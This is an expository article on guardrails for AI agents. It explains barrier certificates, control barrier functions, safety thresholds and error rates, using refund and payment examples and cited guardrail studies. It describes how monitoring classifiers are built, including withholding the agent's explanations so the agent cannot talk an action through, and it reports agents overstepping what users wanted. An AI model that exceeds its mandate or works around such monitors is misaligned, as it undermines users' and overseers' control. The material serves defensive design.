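# Barrier certificates and the safety threshold in guardrails for AI agents

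## What an agent guardrail decides

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions such as sending mail, paying money, editing files or running commands on a computer. A guardrail is a separate check that allows, blocks or changes each action the agent proposes before it runs. Many guardrails decide by computing a score. Some recent ones, including ShieldAgent, a guardrail for agents that browse the web, take the idea for that score from control theory, the branch of engineering that keeps machines such as aircraft and robots within safe limits. In control theory, a barrier certificate is a function of a system's state that satisfies inequalities proving the system can never reach an unsafe state. How much of that proof still holds for a guardrail depends on what the guardrail has to decide and what information it has at that moment.

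### The loop and the check inside it

An agent works in a loop. A user makes a request, such as paying this month's invoices. The language model receives the request and a description of the available tools, then proposes an action. This is usually a tool call, which consists of the name of a tool and its arguments, such as a transfer of 200 euros to a named supplier. Ordinary software executes the call and appends the result, called the observation, to the model's context. The observation might be a confirmation from the bank, an error message, or the text of a web page. The model proposes its next action based on the updated context, and the loop continues until the task is over.

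*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) defines a guardrail as a function that returns a verdict on a candidate action a_t before it runs. Its inputs are a_t, the user's request, the history (a_0, o_0), …, (a_{t−1}, o_{t−1}) and, if there is one, the tool specification, where a_t is the action at step t and o_t is the observation that follows it.

A guardrail must give its verdict before the agent acts because nobody can recall a sent email or, in many cases, a payment. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses an assistant that can send emails and make payments as a running example. Under its three policies, the assistant must never email personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list, must never let the day's transfers to any one recipient exceed a cap, and must send nothing more once the user has revoked access.

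A guardrail can block an action without ending the task. Some guardrails abort the agent's run when they detect something wrong, which also stops the harmless part of the job. Mou and colleagues instead return the guardrail's feedback to the agent so that it can try another way. They report about 65% fewer harmful tool calls on average and roughly 10% more benign tasks completed under prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in content the agent reads). Auto mode, a guardrail in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, works on the same principle. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent gets the reason for each block and looks for a safer path, and the software escalates to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

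### Rules, judges and predictions

The simplest way to reach a verdict is with a fixed rule, which is ordinary code that tests the call against a condition. Before an airline agent cancels a ticket, for example, the code can check that the ticket belongs to the user who asked. Such a rule needs no score and, if written correctly, never allows a call that violates its condition. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examined the written requirements for three kinds of agent (customer service, an in-car voice assistant and a medical records assistant) and found that rules could enforce 93 of 126, or 74%. Most needed only a check on the call's arguments.

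That share probably overstates somewhat how much rules can cover, because the study could only use agents with requirements precise enough to check, and a language model had drafted the medical ones. Of the 80 agent safety benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 61% have no stated requirements. Even a written requirement can be hard to code. For example, "Do not proactively offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it" doesn't define what counts as asking. In Ray's example, code can add up transfers and compare them with the cap, but deciding whether an email contains personal data requires interpreting what it means.

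For questions of meaning, designers use a classifier or a judge model, often a second language model that receives the proposed action with some of its context and returns a label or a number. Auto mode combines this with rules that allow a fixed list of tools that cannot modify anything, such as file search, and edits inside the project folder. Shell commands, web requests and most other calls go to the classifier, which sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations or the tool outputs. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot use them to get an action approved, and the outputs because hostile instructions tend to arrive in them. As a result, the classifier sometimes cannot tell whether the agent looked up a value or made it up.

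Some guardrails also predict the consequences of an action. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sets up a Python project and changes the operating system's version of Python to get the code running. The upgrade looks harmless as a single step, but it later breaks the package manager and other services that depended on the old version, and the repair may require reinstalling the system. SafePred therefore uses a language model to predict a candidate action's immediate effect and its longer-term effect on the task, and to list the safety policies that this outcome would violate. It then uses a fixed formula to convert the list into a risk number.

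Predictions help only to the extent that they are accurate and the agent uses them well. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents without predictions, agents that received them as advice, and agents whose actions could be blocked when a bad outcome was predicted. In digital office tasks, blocking raised the score for keeping to the rules with all four models tested, but used about six times as many tokens. In simulated household tasks, blocking lowered the share of confirmed safe successes for three of the four models. The predictions also became much less reliable the further ahead they reached.

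### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A rule gives a yes or no, but a judge or a predictor often gives a number, so someone also has to choose a threshold. Suppose a judge scores the assistant's emails from 0 to 1, where 1 means clearly safe, and an email to a new supplier gets 0.7. The email goes out if the threshold is 0.6, but not if it is 0.8.

Verbal labels can also hide the choice of a threshold. Mou and colleagues label the tool calls in their test data as safe, controversial or unsafe. Their "strict mode" counts controversial calls as unsafe, while their "loose mode" counts them as safe. In one part of the data, 315 of 731 calls are labeled controversial, so the correct answer for 43% of the calls depends on the mode.

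Wherever the threshold is set, a guardrail can allow an unsafe action (a missed violation) or stop a safe one (an unnecessary block). The following made-up case has 100 proposed actions, 10 of them unsafe.

| | Allowed | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | 2 (missed violations) | 8 | 10 |
| Safe actions | 81 | 9 (unnecessary blocks) | 90 |
| Total | 83 | 17 | 100 |

The two error rates have different denominators. The guardrail misses 2 of 10 unsafe actions (20%) and needlessly blocks 9 of 90 safe ones (10%). Because safe actions are so much more common, more than half of all blocks (9 of 17) stop something harmless. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because this guardrail is right 89 times out of 100, while one that allowed everything would be right 90 times and catch no unsafe actions. Zhao and colleagues found this problem in practice when they tested prediction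 models, where good accuracy went together with weak detection of the risky cases.

Anthropic reports that, on its own data, the complete auto mode system blocked 0.4% of benign actions in 10,000 tool calls by its employees and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted. The 17% is a rough figure because the sample is so small. When measured alone, the classifier's first stage, a quick filter instructed to err on the side of blocking, blocked more benign actions (8.5%) but missed fewer violations (6.6%).

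A guardrail can look very good when only one kind of error is measured. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans since August 2026, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. The experimenters replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands and auto mode stopped 89%. This is strong evidence that people who click through prompts miss most violations. The comparison included only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones the testers or auto mode would have blocked.

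### Which way the numbers point

Comparing guardrails across papers takes care because authors differ on which outcome they call "positive". Anthropic, Mou and colleagues, and Zhao and colleagues use it for danger, so a false negative is a missed violation. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) uses it for safety, so a false negative is an unnecessary block. Its guardrail, ReGuard, has a false negative rate of 0.01 in simulated driving, which means that it wrongly rates as unsafe 1% of the actions after which the car could still have stayed safe. Under the other convention, the same rate would mean that it lets through 1% of dangerous actions. ReGuard's weakness is its true negative rate of 0.56, which means that it rated as safe 44% of the actions after which its own recovery manoeuvres failed.

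Ray's judge flags a violation when its score reaches the threshold, and SafePred allows an action when its risk is at most τ. In both cases, a high score indicates danger, and raising the threshold makes the guardrail less strict.

From here on, a high safety score means safe, and an action may run only if its score reaches the safety threshold, so a higher threshold is stricter. If a paper instead requires a risk r to be at most τ, we treat −r as the safety score and −τ as the threshold. We also report error rates as rates of missed violations and unnecessary blocks, whatever terms the original papers use. The barrier certificate B is an exception and keeps its traditional direction, so a high B means the system is in danger.

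### From safe actions to safe states

Whether an action is safe often depends on where the agent is when it acts, which the table of 100 actions left out. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and recompiles a program. A file in the project folder specifies what the command deletes, so the same command can delete only temporary files in one folder and the source code and its entire history in another.

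Their guardrail, Caper, deals with this by running each command in an isolated container, recording what it does, and restoring the earlier contents if a judge model objects to the effects. They tested it on 102 dangerous tasks they built, each paired with a safe twin that has the same request and command but runs a harmless tool. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems, while Caper blocked 1.0% of the safe twins. The method suits commands whose effects stay inside the container, so it can't be used to try out a payment first.

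The difference between the two folders is a difference in state, meaning everything about the agent and its surroundings that affects what can happen next. For the payments assistant, the state includes the total already sent today. If the daily cap is 500 euros, three transfers of 200 euros to the same supplier each look ordinary on their own, but the third breaks the policy because it brings the total to 600.

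The safe set is the set of acceptable states. In this example, it contains every state in which each recipient's total for the day is at or below the cap. A set is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it never leaves it. The safe set is not forward invariant under the payments assistant alone, but a simple guardrail makes it so by blocking any transfer that would push a total over the cap. Every total starts the day at zero, so the system starts inside the set. An allowed transfer keeps the total within the cap and a blocked one leaves it unchanged, so no sequence of proposed transfers, however long or malicious, can take the system outside the set.

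The argument is short because Ray's model assumes that blocking is always harmless. A blocked action has no outside effect in the model, so blocking can never turn an acceptable history into an unacceptable one. In many other situations, blocking can cause harm. For example, if a car is heading for an obstacle, an agent that refuses to steer causes the accident.

Pandya and colleagues also study a shopping agent that must bring a cart under budget with a limited number of removals before checkout. Suppose the budget is 50 dollars, the agent has two removals left, and the cart totals 80 dollars, with items at 20, 15, 15, 10, 10, 5 and 5. Removing the 20 and a 15 leaves 45, which is within budget. But if the agent first removes a 5, the lowest total it can still reach is 55. A check that tested only whether each step reduced the overspend would approve that removal, even though it makes the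 budget unattainable.

Pandya and colleagues distinguish the failure set, which is all the states to avoid, from the safe set, which is all the states from which some course of action keeps the system out of failure forever. A car that is ten metres from a wall and moving too fast to stop or turn in time has not failed yet, but it is already outside the safe set.

They also tested a guardrail that ignores the difference. They trained a classifier to flag a driving action only if the very next state would be a failure, and paired it with a recovery policy that reached the goal safely in 81.9% of runs when it drove alone. The combination did not substantially improve on the unguarded agents, because the classifier flagged actions too late for any recovery. A guardrail for such a system has to recognise the last state from which the system can still avoid failure. It therefore needs to test,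 from the present state and the proposed action, both whether this step looks safe and whether the system can stay safe from then on. A barrier certificate provides such a test.

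## Barrier certificates and the test they give for each action

Control engineers developed barrier certificates for systems whose behaviour is already fixed, such as a machine together with its controller, so there are no actions to approve or block. The engineer wants to know whether the system can ever enter an unsafe region from any of its permitted starting states. Simulation can't settle this, because it covers only the starting states someone tries and the length of time simulated. Another approach is to compute the reachable set, which is every state the system can get to, and check that it contains no unsafe states. For most nonlinear systems, nobody can compute that set exactly.

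*Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) showed how to prove a system safe without computing the set of states it can reach. The method looks for a function B that assigns every state a number, at or below zero where the system starts and above zero where it is unsafe. If B never rises as the system moves, the system can't get from a starting state to an unsafe one. The method also covers hybrid systems, which combine smooth motion with sudden switches, as when a controller turns on and off. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2007), written with George Pappas, also covers random systems, where a certificate gives an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

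Barrier certificates resemble Lyapunov functions, an older tool that engineers use to prove that a system settles down. A ball rolling in a bowl with friction keeps losing energy, so it must come to rest at the bottom, and we can conclude this without calculating its path. A Lyapunov function generalises this energy. It is positive everywhere except at the resting point, and it falls along every path. A barrier certificate also must not rise along any path, but it needs the right sign only on the starting states and the unsafe states. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the mathematics back to a theorem on invariant sets that Nagumo proved in the 1940s, which researchers working on barrier certificates seem to have rediscovered independently.

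### Three conditions and a short proof

Let x be the state, and let dx/dt = f(x) describe how it changes over time. Prajna and Rantzer (2005), in *On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates*, state the conditions on a smooth function B as follows:

- **Start:** B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state.
- **Unsafe:** B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
- **No increase:** dB/dt ≤ 0 at every state in the region under study.

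Here dB/dt is the rate at which B changes as the system moves. By the chain rule, it equals the slope of B multiplied by f(x), or the dot product of the gradient of B with f(x) if there are several state variables. An engineer can therefore calculate it at any state without knowing how the system got there.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a path begins at a starting state and reaches an unsafe state at some time T, without leaving the region under study. B is at most 0 at the start and never increases along the path, so it is still at most 0 at time T. But B is above 0 at every unsafe state, so no such path exists. Since T can be any time, the guarantee has no time limit.

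A one-variable example shows how much freedom these conditions leave in choosing B. In a system where dx/dt = −x, x always moves toward 0. The system can start anywhere with |x| ≤ 1, and states with |x| ≥ 2 are unsafe. One candidate is B = x² − c, where c is a constant.

The rate of change is dB/dt = 2x · (−x) = −2x², which is never positive, whatever c is. Among the starting states, B is largest at x = 1 and x = −1, where it equals 1 − c, so the start condition holds if c is at least 1. Among the unsafe states, B is smallest at x = 2 and x = −2, where it equals 4 − c, so the unsafe condition holds if c is less than 4. B is therefore a valid certificate for every c with 1 ≤ c < 4.

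The boundary B = 0 lies at |x| = √c, which can be anywhere from 1 to just below 2, and all these certificates prove the same fact about the system. Other values of c make the proof fail, although the system is just as safe. With c = 4, B is 0 rather than positive at x = 2. With c = 0.5, B is already 0.5 at x = 1, where the system may start.

The argument doesn't need B to be non-increasing everywhere, because a path can only get from B ≤ 0 to B > 0 by crossing the boundary where B = 0. The main theorem of Prajna and Jadbabaie therefore requires dB/dt ≤ 0 only at states where B = 0. However, this condition can hold even when the system is unsafe. Let dx/dt = 1, with starting states x ≤ −1, unsafe states x ≥ 1 and B = x³. The only state with B = 0 is x = 0, where dB/dt = 3x² = 0, so B meets the condition. But x keeps increasing through 0 and reaches the unsafe states at x = 1.

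The test misses this crossing because B is flat at the boundary. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) uses a strict inequality (dB/dt < 0 where B = 0), which excludes the example. Ames and colleagues instead exclude any function whose slope is zero on the boundary. The three conditions listed above avoid this problem, since x³ increases at every state except 0 and so fails the no-increase condition.

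An AI agent moves in steps, and one step can jump over a boundary. For such systems, the no-increase condition becomes B(next) ≤ B(now) for every step the system can take from every state. *On the Completeness and Ordering of Path-Complete Barrier Functions* (Anand, Jungers and colleagues, 2025) proves safety by chaining these inequalities. B after the last step is at most B after the step before, and so on back to the start, where B is at most 0.

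Prajna and Rantzer give an example with four states, in which state 1 is the start and state 4 is unsafe. The system can move from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 2 to 4. A certificate would need B(1) ≤ 0 and B(4) > 0, but the possible moves require B(4) ≤ B(2) ≤ B(1). These conditions contradict each other, so no certificate exists, and the system can reach state 4 through state 2. If the system could move from 4 to 2 but not from 2 to 4, setting B to 0 at states 1, 2 and 3 and to 1 at state 4 would prove the system safe.

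### How engineers find a certificate

Checking a certificate is usually easier than finding one. According to Taheri and colleagues, no algorithm can decide safety for all systems, even when the equations are very simple. Practical methods therefore search within a limited family of functions.

Prajna and Jadbabaie search among polynomials of a fixed form, such as all polynomials of degree four, and leave the coefficients open. Each condition then requires some polynomial to be never negative on some set. Testing whether an arbitrary polynomial is ever negative is computationally very hard, so they test the stronger property of being a sum of squares, such as x² + (x − 3)², which can never be negative. Software for semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, looks for coefficients with which every condition can be written as a sum of squares.

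The example B = x² − c is small enough to do this by hand. The no-increase condition holds because −dB/dt = 2x² is twice a square, so it is never negative. For the start condition, 1 − x² is at least 0 exactly at the starting states, and −B − (1 − x²) = c − 1. If c ≥ 1, then −B is at least 1 − x², so B is at most 0 at every starting state. For the unsafe condition, x² − 4 is at least 0 exactly at the unsafe states, and B − (x² − 4) = 4 − c. If c < 4, then B is greater than x² − 4, so B is positive at every unsafe state. This gives the same range, 1 ≤ c < 4, without checking states individually.

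The search for B is straightforward when B must not increase anywhere, because any weighted average of two certificates is then also a certificate, as convex optimisation requires. This isn't guaranteed when the condition is tested only on the boundary, so Prajna and Jadbabaie alternate between improving B and improving the other unknowns. In one of their examples, a controller switches on and off while an outside disturbance acts on the system. The first round proved safety for disturbances of up to 0.005, the second up to 0.625 and the third up to 1, which was the goal.

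The computation required grows quickly with the number of state variables, and in practice the method handles only polynomials of low degree. Later researchers therefore trained neural networks to serve as B and combined them with a verifier, often an SMT solver (a program that determines whether a set of mathematical statements can all be true at once). The verifier looks for a state that violates one of the conditions. If it finds one, training continues with that counterexample, and if it proves that none exists, the network is a certificate. The guarantee comes entirely from the verifier, so no learned function has it without that check, including the barrier functions that researchers now train for language models.

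Taheri and colleagues had language models propose barrier certificates. Their software tested each proposal on 5,000 sample states and sent those that passed to SMT solvers for proof. On a benchmark of 100 systems, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 with a single prompt and 90 when it also received solved examples of similar systems and feedback on failed attempts. With the same additions, ChatGPT-4o improved from 17 to 46.

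One of these systems moves in steps and has two state variables, x₁ and x₂. Its certificate is B = x₁² + x₂² − 0.5. The sum of squares is at most 0.4625 at the starting states and at least 0.5625 at the unsafe ones, so any constant from 0.4625 up to but not including 0.5625 could replace 0.5. This range is much narrower than in the one-variable example because the starting states lie closer to the unsafe ones.

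Researchers have also made certificates easier to find by weakening the no-increase condition. In *Exponential-Condition-Based Barrier Certificate Generation for Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems*, Kong, He and colleagues (2013) replace it with dB/dt ≤ λB, where λ is a constant. Setting λ = 0 gives the original condition. If λ is negative, B may rise while it is below zero, but the allowed rate of increase shrinks as B approaches zero. They prove that B at time t is at most e^(λt) times its starting value, so if B starts at or below zero, it stays there.

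A tank that fills toward a level of 1 shows the difference. Let dx/dt = 1 − x, with the tank starting empty (x = 0) and levels of 2 or more unsafe. The function B = x − 1 starts at −1 and rises toward 0, so it fails the original condition. But dB/dt = 1 − x = −B, so it satisfies the new one with λ = −1. The new condition is stricter where B is positive, because B has to fall there, while the original let it stay constant. *Pegasus* (2020) describes two further generalisations. Dai and colleagues replaced λB with a more general function of B, and vector barrier certificates use several functions together.

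A search can fail even when the system is safe, because the family of functions may be too small or the search may have stopped too early. If Prajna and Jadbabaie had stopped after the first round in their example with the disturbance, they would have proved safety only for disturbances 200 times smaller than those the system could withstand.

Prajna and Rantzer prove that every safe system has a barrier certificate under certain technical assumptions. One assumption is that some smooth function strictly decreases along every path in the region. This is impossible if the region contains a resting point, although they offer ways around the problem in some cases. Without such assumptions, a safe system may have no certificate. In *Characterization of Safety and Conditional Invariance for Nonlinear Systems*, Maghenem and Sanfelice (2019) present a class of safe systems for which no continuous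 function of the state alone is a certificate. They then turn to functions that also depend on time.

### From checking a system to choosing an action

A barrier certificate applies to a system whose next state depends only on its present state. When a driver or an AI agent controls the system, the next state also depends on the action, so the engineer needs to know which actions keep the system safe. Researchers studying this question usually replace B with h = −B, so that the safe set contains the states with h ≥ 0 and a higher h means a larger safety margin.

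The simplest approach allows only actions that keep h from falling, as the first control version of a barrier certificate did. This keeps the system safe but is much too strict. A car 100 metres behind another could never move closer, even if 40 metres would be a safe distance.

Ames and co-authors introduced a different kind of control barrier function in 2014 and refined it in 2017. In the form that Ames and colleagues present in their 2019 survey, h is a control barrier function if at every state at least one available action satisfies

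dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is a positive constant times h. Far inside the safe set, h may fall quickly. The closer it gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. If h is negative because of noise or an error in the model, the condition requires it to rise, which brings the system back toward the safe set. This is the same inequality as in Kong and colleagues' condition, with α(h) = −λh and λ negative, except that there is now an action to choose.

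For a car following another, Ames and colleagues use h = D − τv, where D is the distance to the car ahead, v is the speed of the following car and τ is the minimum time gap. Suppose τ is 2 seconds, both cars travel at 20 metres per second and D is 60 metres, so h = 60 − 40 = 20. While the speeds are equal, D isn't changing, so an acceleration of a (in metres per second squared) makes h fall at a rate of 2a. With α(h) = 0.1h, the condition becomes −2a ≥ −2, so the car may accelerate at up to 1 metre per second squared. If D is 40 metres, h is 0 and the car may not accelerate. If D is 30 metres, h is −10 and the car has to brake at 0.5 metres per second squared or more.

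If h is a control barrier function and its slope isn't zero on the boundary of the safe set, any sufficiently smooth rule for choosing actions that always satisfies the condition keeps the system in that set. Ames and colleagues also show, conversely, that if some rule keeps the system inside a closed and bounded safe set, and the slope of h isn't zero on its boundary, then h satisfies the condition throughout the set for some α. In this sense the condition is no stricter than safety requires, but a particular α can still rule out safe actions. With 0.01h in place of 0.1h, the car 60 metres behind could accelerate at only 0.1.

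### The safety filter

The condition leaves most of the decision to the driver. If a proposed action violates the condition, a safety filter replaces it with the closest action that satisfies the condition. Given a proposed action k, the filter chooses the executed action u to minimise ½‖u − k‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h). In the example at 60 metres, the filter leaves a requested acceleration of 0.5 unchanged and reduces a request for 2 to 1.

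In the systems that Ames and colleagues consider, dh/dt depends linearly on the action, so the filter can choose an action by solving a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem. With a single condition and no limits on the actions, an explicit formula gives the answer. But real brakes and motors have limits. If a car needs to brake harder than it can, no available action satisfies the condition. A function h that allows such a state is not a control barrier function for that car, even if it seems like a reasonable measure of distance.

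A guardrail that works as a safety filter needs a measure of how far apart two actions are. Accelerations and sums of money can be measured this way, but there is no action halfway between sending a customer's file to a stranger and not sending it. The filter can usually only allow or block actions like that.

Since agents act in steps, a guardrail for them needs a version of the condition that doesn't use rates of change. The discrete form is

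h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(now),

where γ is a number above 0 and at most 1. Agrawal and Sreenath applied discrete control barrier functions to a two-legged robot in 2017, in a paper that the survey *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) cites. A form of the inequality was already in Prajna and Jadbabaie's 2004 paper, as a condition on sudden switches: B(next) ≤ σB(now) for a constant σ of at least 0. With h = −B and σ = 1 − γ, the two inequalities are the same.

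After each step, h is at least 1 − γ times its previous value. After n steps, it is therefore at least (1 − γ)ⁿ times its starting value, so it never becomes negative if it started at or above zero. With γ = 1, the condition is just h(next) ≥ 0, so the system may reach the boundary in a single step. A smaller γ forces it to approach more gradually.

### A refund agent with a limit

Suppose an agent handles refunds for a shop and may pay out at most 1,000 euros a day. It has already paid 600 today. Let h be the limit minus the amount paid, so h = 1,000 − 600 = 400. A refund of r euros would reduce h to 400 − r, which the guardrail can calculate exactly before the agent pays it. The condition is 400 − r ≥ (1 − γ) · 400, which simplifies to r ≤ 400γ. The next refund can therefore be at most 400 euros at γ = 1, 200 at γ = 0.5 and 40 at γ = 0.1.

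After each refund, the guardrail repeats the calculation with the new h. The table shows what happens if the agent always pays the largest amount the condition allows.

| γ | Largest refund now | Largest refund after that | Total after ten such refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 | about 399.6 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 36 | about 260.5 |

The day's total never exceeds 1,000 at any of these values. Lowering γ limits how fast the agent can use up the remaining room but doesn't change the safe set. At γ = 1, a customer who is owed 300 gets it at once. At γ = 0.5, the guardrail stops that refund even though it would bring the total only to 900, which is unnecessary if the limit is the only concern. The agent could still refund the 300 by paying 200 and then 100. At γ = 0.1, it would need at least 14 payments.

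As long as h is exact, γ = 1 is enough to enforce the limit, and smaller values only add delay. Smaller values help when h might be wrong. Suppose an employee has paid 150 euros by hand and the system hasn't recorded it yet, so the true room is 250. At γ = 1 the guardrail would allow a refund of 400, and the total would reach 1,150. At γ = 0.5 it would allow 200, for a total of 950. The system might then record the employee's payment before the next refund. If it didn't, the next refund of 100 would still break the limit, so a small γ leaves more time to correct the error but doesn't remove it.

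This example also shows a problem with changing actions. At γ = 0.5, a safety filter would reduce the 300-euro refund to 200 euros, the closest permitted amount. The customer would get the wrong sum, and the agent might record the case as closed. It may be better to block the refund and tell the agent why, as ToolSafe does with harmful tool calls, so that the agent can split the payment or ask a person.

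### Payments already scheduled

Suppose that 500 euros of other refunds are scheduled to go out tonight and nobody can cancel them. Only 600 has left the account so far, so h is still 400 and the state looks safe. At γ = 0.5 the guardrail would approve another 200. But even if it blocks every new refund, tonight's payments will bring the total to 1,100 and h to −100.

When the scheduled payments go out, no action by the agent can satisfy the condition, since even γ = 1 requires h to be at least 0 afterwards. So h = 1,000 − paid is not a control barrier function for this system, although it was for the system without scheduled payments. The agent has already left the safe set, like the car moving too fast to stop before the wall.

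The check also doesn't catch an excessive payment when the agent schedules it. Scheduling a refund for later doesn't change the amount paid, so h stays the same and the condition holds. A guardrail with this h would let the agent schedule a refund of 500 euros or even 50,000 euros.

Robots present the same difficulty. A motor's force changes a robot's speed immediately but its position only afterwards, so the action doesn't immediately affect a condition that only limits position. Ames and colleagues therefore include speed in the condition and, where necessary, higher rates of change. In a simulation, this method kept a walking robot's feet on stepping stones.

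For the refund agent, the repair is to count money as soon as the agent commits it:

h = 1,000 − paid − scheduled.

Before anyone scheduled the 500 euros, this h was 400. Scheduling them would have lowered it to −100, so the guardrail would have blocked that action at any γ. Paying a scheduled refund raises the amount paid and lowers the amount scheduled by the same sum, so h doesn't change. Every action that can lower h now has to pass the check first, and the total stays within the limit if the day starts with h at or above zero.

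If the 500 euros are already on their way, the repaired h correctly gives −100, but blocking new refunds won't undo that commitment. Someone has to cancel at least 100 euros of it or raise the limit.

When some payments can be cancelled, a more general construction from Ames and colleagues gives a better h. It starts with the plain limit, here 1,000 − paid, and a fallback, a course of action the system can switch to at any time, such as hard braking for a car. The value of h at a state is the lowest value the plain limit will ever reach if the system follows the fallback from that state.

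If the fallback is to pay no new refunds and let the scheduled ones go out, the total reaches 1,100 and h is −100, as before. If 300 of the 500 euros can still be cancelled and the fallback cancels them, the total ends at 800 and h is 200. The agent may then pay another 200 euros at γ = 1, or 100 at γ = 0.5. This is safe only if the guardrail cancels the 300 euros before tonight, so the guarantee also depends on the software that cancels payments.

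Both repairs change what h takes into account but not the condition itself. Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Methods for Safety Verification of Time-Delay Systems*, do something similar for systems in which past states affect the present rate of change. Their certificate assigns a number to a stretch of the system's history, because the current state alone doesn't determine what happens next.

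## Four things called a threshold

The refund agent's guardrail depends on two numbers that an engineer can change, and either could be called its threshold. The daily limit sets the level, which is the point where h reaches zero, and γ is the rate, which sets how much of the remaining room one refund may use. "Threshold" can also mean the tolerance, a fixed loss that a check allows at each step, or the risk bound, an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state. Raising the level makes a guardrail stricter, while raising any of the other three makes it looser.

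Papers use the same Greek letter for different thresholds. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) mentions γ as the rate but mostly uses α = 1 − γ, which is stricter when it is higher. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023) uses γ for a level. In *Safety Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Lavaei, Soudjani and Frazzoli, 2022), γ is how much a danger score may rise on average at each step. The definitions of ε in ShieldAgent and θ in ProbGuard, a guardrail that predicts an agent's chance of staying safe, also need checking.

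### The level

The level is the number c in the requirement h ≥ c. A judge that lets an email go out only if the email scores at least 0.6 uses a level of 0.6. For a barrier function, the level is normally 0, but an engineer who wants more caution might keep the same h and require h ≥ 0.2.

The stricter requirement describes a smaller set, but the system may not stay in it. Let h(x) = x, and suppose x halves at every step. A nonnegative number stays nonnegative when halved, so the system never leaves the set x ≥ 0. h also satisfies the discrete condition with γ = 0.5, since h(next) is half of h(now). But from x = 0.3 the system moves to 0.15, so it leaves the set x ≥ 0.2 in one step.

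Ames and colleagues intended a control barrier function to protect the set h ≥ 0 but not the levels inside it, since protecting every level would prevent h from ever falling.

To protect the level c, the guardrail has to apply the condition to h − c:

h(next) − c ≥ (1 − γ) · (h(now) − c).

This is the same as h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(now) + γc, so the correction adds γc to the original requirement. The earlier proof then applies to h − c, which never becomes negative if it starts at or above zero. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) has a continuous-time version: if any smooth function satisfies its own barrier inequality, the set where that function is nonnegative is forward invariant.

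Suppose the shop wants to keep 100 of its remaining 400 euros in reserve, and γ is 0.5. Under the original condition, the agent could pay refunds of 200, 100 and then 50 euros, leaving only 50. Under the corrected condition, the first refund can be at most half of 400 − 100, or 150 euros. If the agent pays that much, the next refund can be at most 75 euros, and the balance never falls below 100.

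Even with the correction, some levels can't be achieved. In the halving example there is no action to choose, so nothing can keep x above 0.2, and the corrected condition fails for every γ. Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt (2026), in *On the Degree of Safety*, call this intrinsic infeasibility. If no available action can keep the system in a set, no function that represents the set can be a valid control barrier function for it.

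Lowering the level is easier. If h satisfies the original condition, then for any positive ε,

h(next) + ε ≥ (1 − γ) · (h(now) + ε) + γε.

This is more than the condition for the level −ε requires. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames point out that the guarantee therefore also covers the larger set, provided the condition holds at the extra states. An engineer can then relax a certified level without a new proof, but tightening it requires one.

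### The scale behind a level

A level such as 0.1 means nothing until the scale of the score is fixed. Multiplying h by 10 doesn't change where it is negative, and it multiplies both sides of the discrete condition by 10, so h and 10h certify the same set with the same γ. But h ≥ 0.1 and 10h ≥ 0.1 are different requirements, because the second is the same as h ≥ 0.01. For the refund agent, a level of 100 keeps 100 euros in reserve if h is in euros and one euro if h is in cents.

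A change of unit at least preserves the order of the states, but other changes may not. For example, a payments assistant is allowed to pay supplier A up to 1,000 euros a day and supplier B up to 100. One engineer defines h as the smaller of the two remaining amounts, and another defines it as the smaller of the two remaining fractions of the caps. Both functions are nonnegative exactly when the assistant has kept to both caps.

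On Monday afternoon the assistant has 200 euros left for A and 60 for B, so h is 60 by amount and 0.2 by share. On Tuesday afternoon it has 600 left for A and 30 for B, so h is 30 by amount and 0.3 by share. Monday looks safer by amount and Tuesday looks safer by share.

Lin and colleagues prove that a valid control barrier function h can be modified to take any chosen positive value at each of finitely many states strictly inside the safe set, and still be a valid control barrier function for that set. They multiply h by a positive function that differs from 1 only in small regions around the chosen states. This keeps the sign of h the same everywhere, so the safe set doesn't change. The new function may fall faster inside the set, but a larger α allows for this.

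So a higher h doesn't by itself mean a safer state. Lin and colleagues warn that rewarding a learning system for high values of h could even favour states closer to the boundary. They propose measuring how much of the available control is needed to keep the system safe, a measure that doesn't depend on the choice of h.

A level on a probability avoids the problem, because probabilities have a fixed scale. *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses such a level for a simulated car on slippery roads. The score Ψ is the probability that the car will meet its safety requirement over a fixed number of future steps, and the user chooses the minimum, 1 − ε. The paper's condition has the corrected form, with 1 − ε as the level c.

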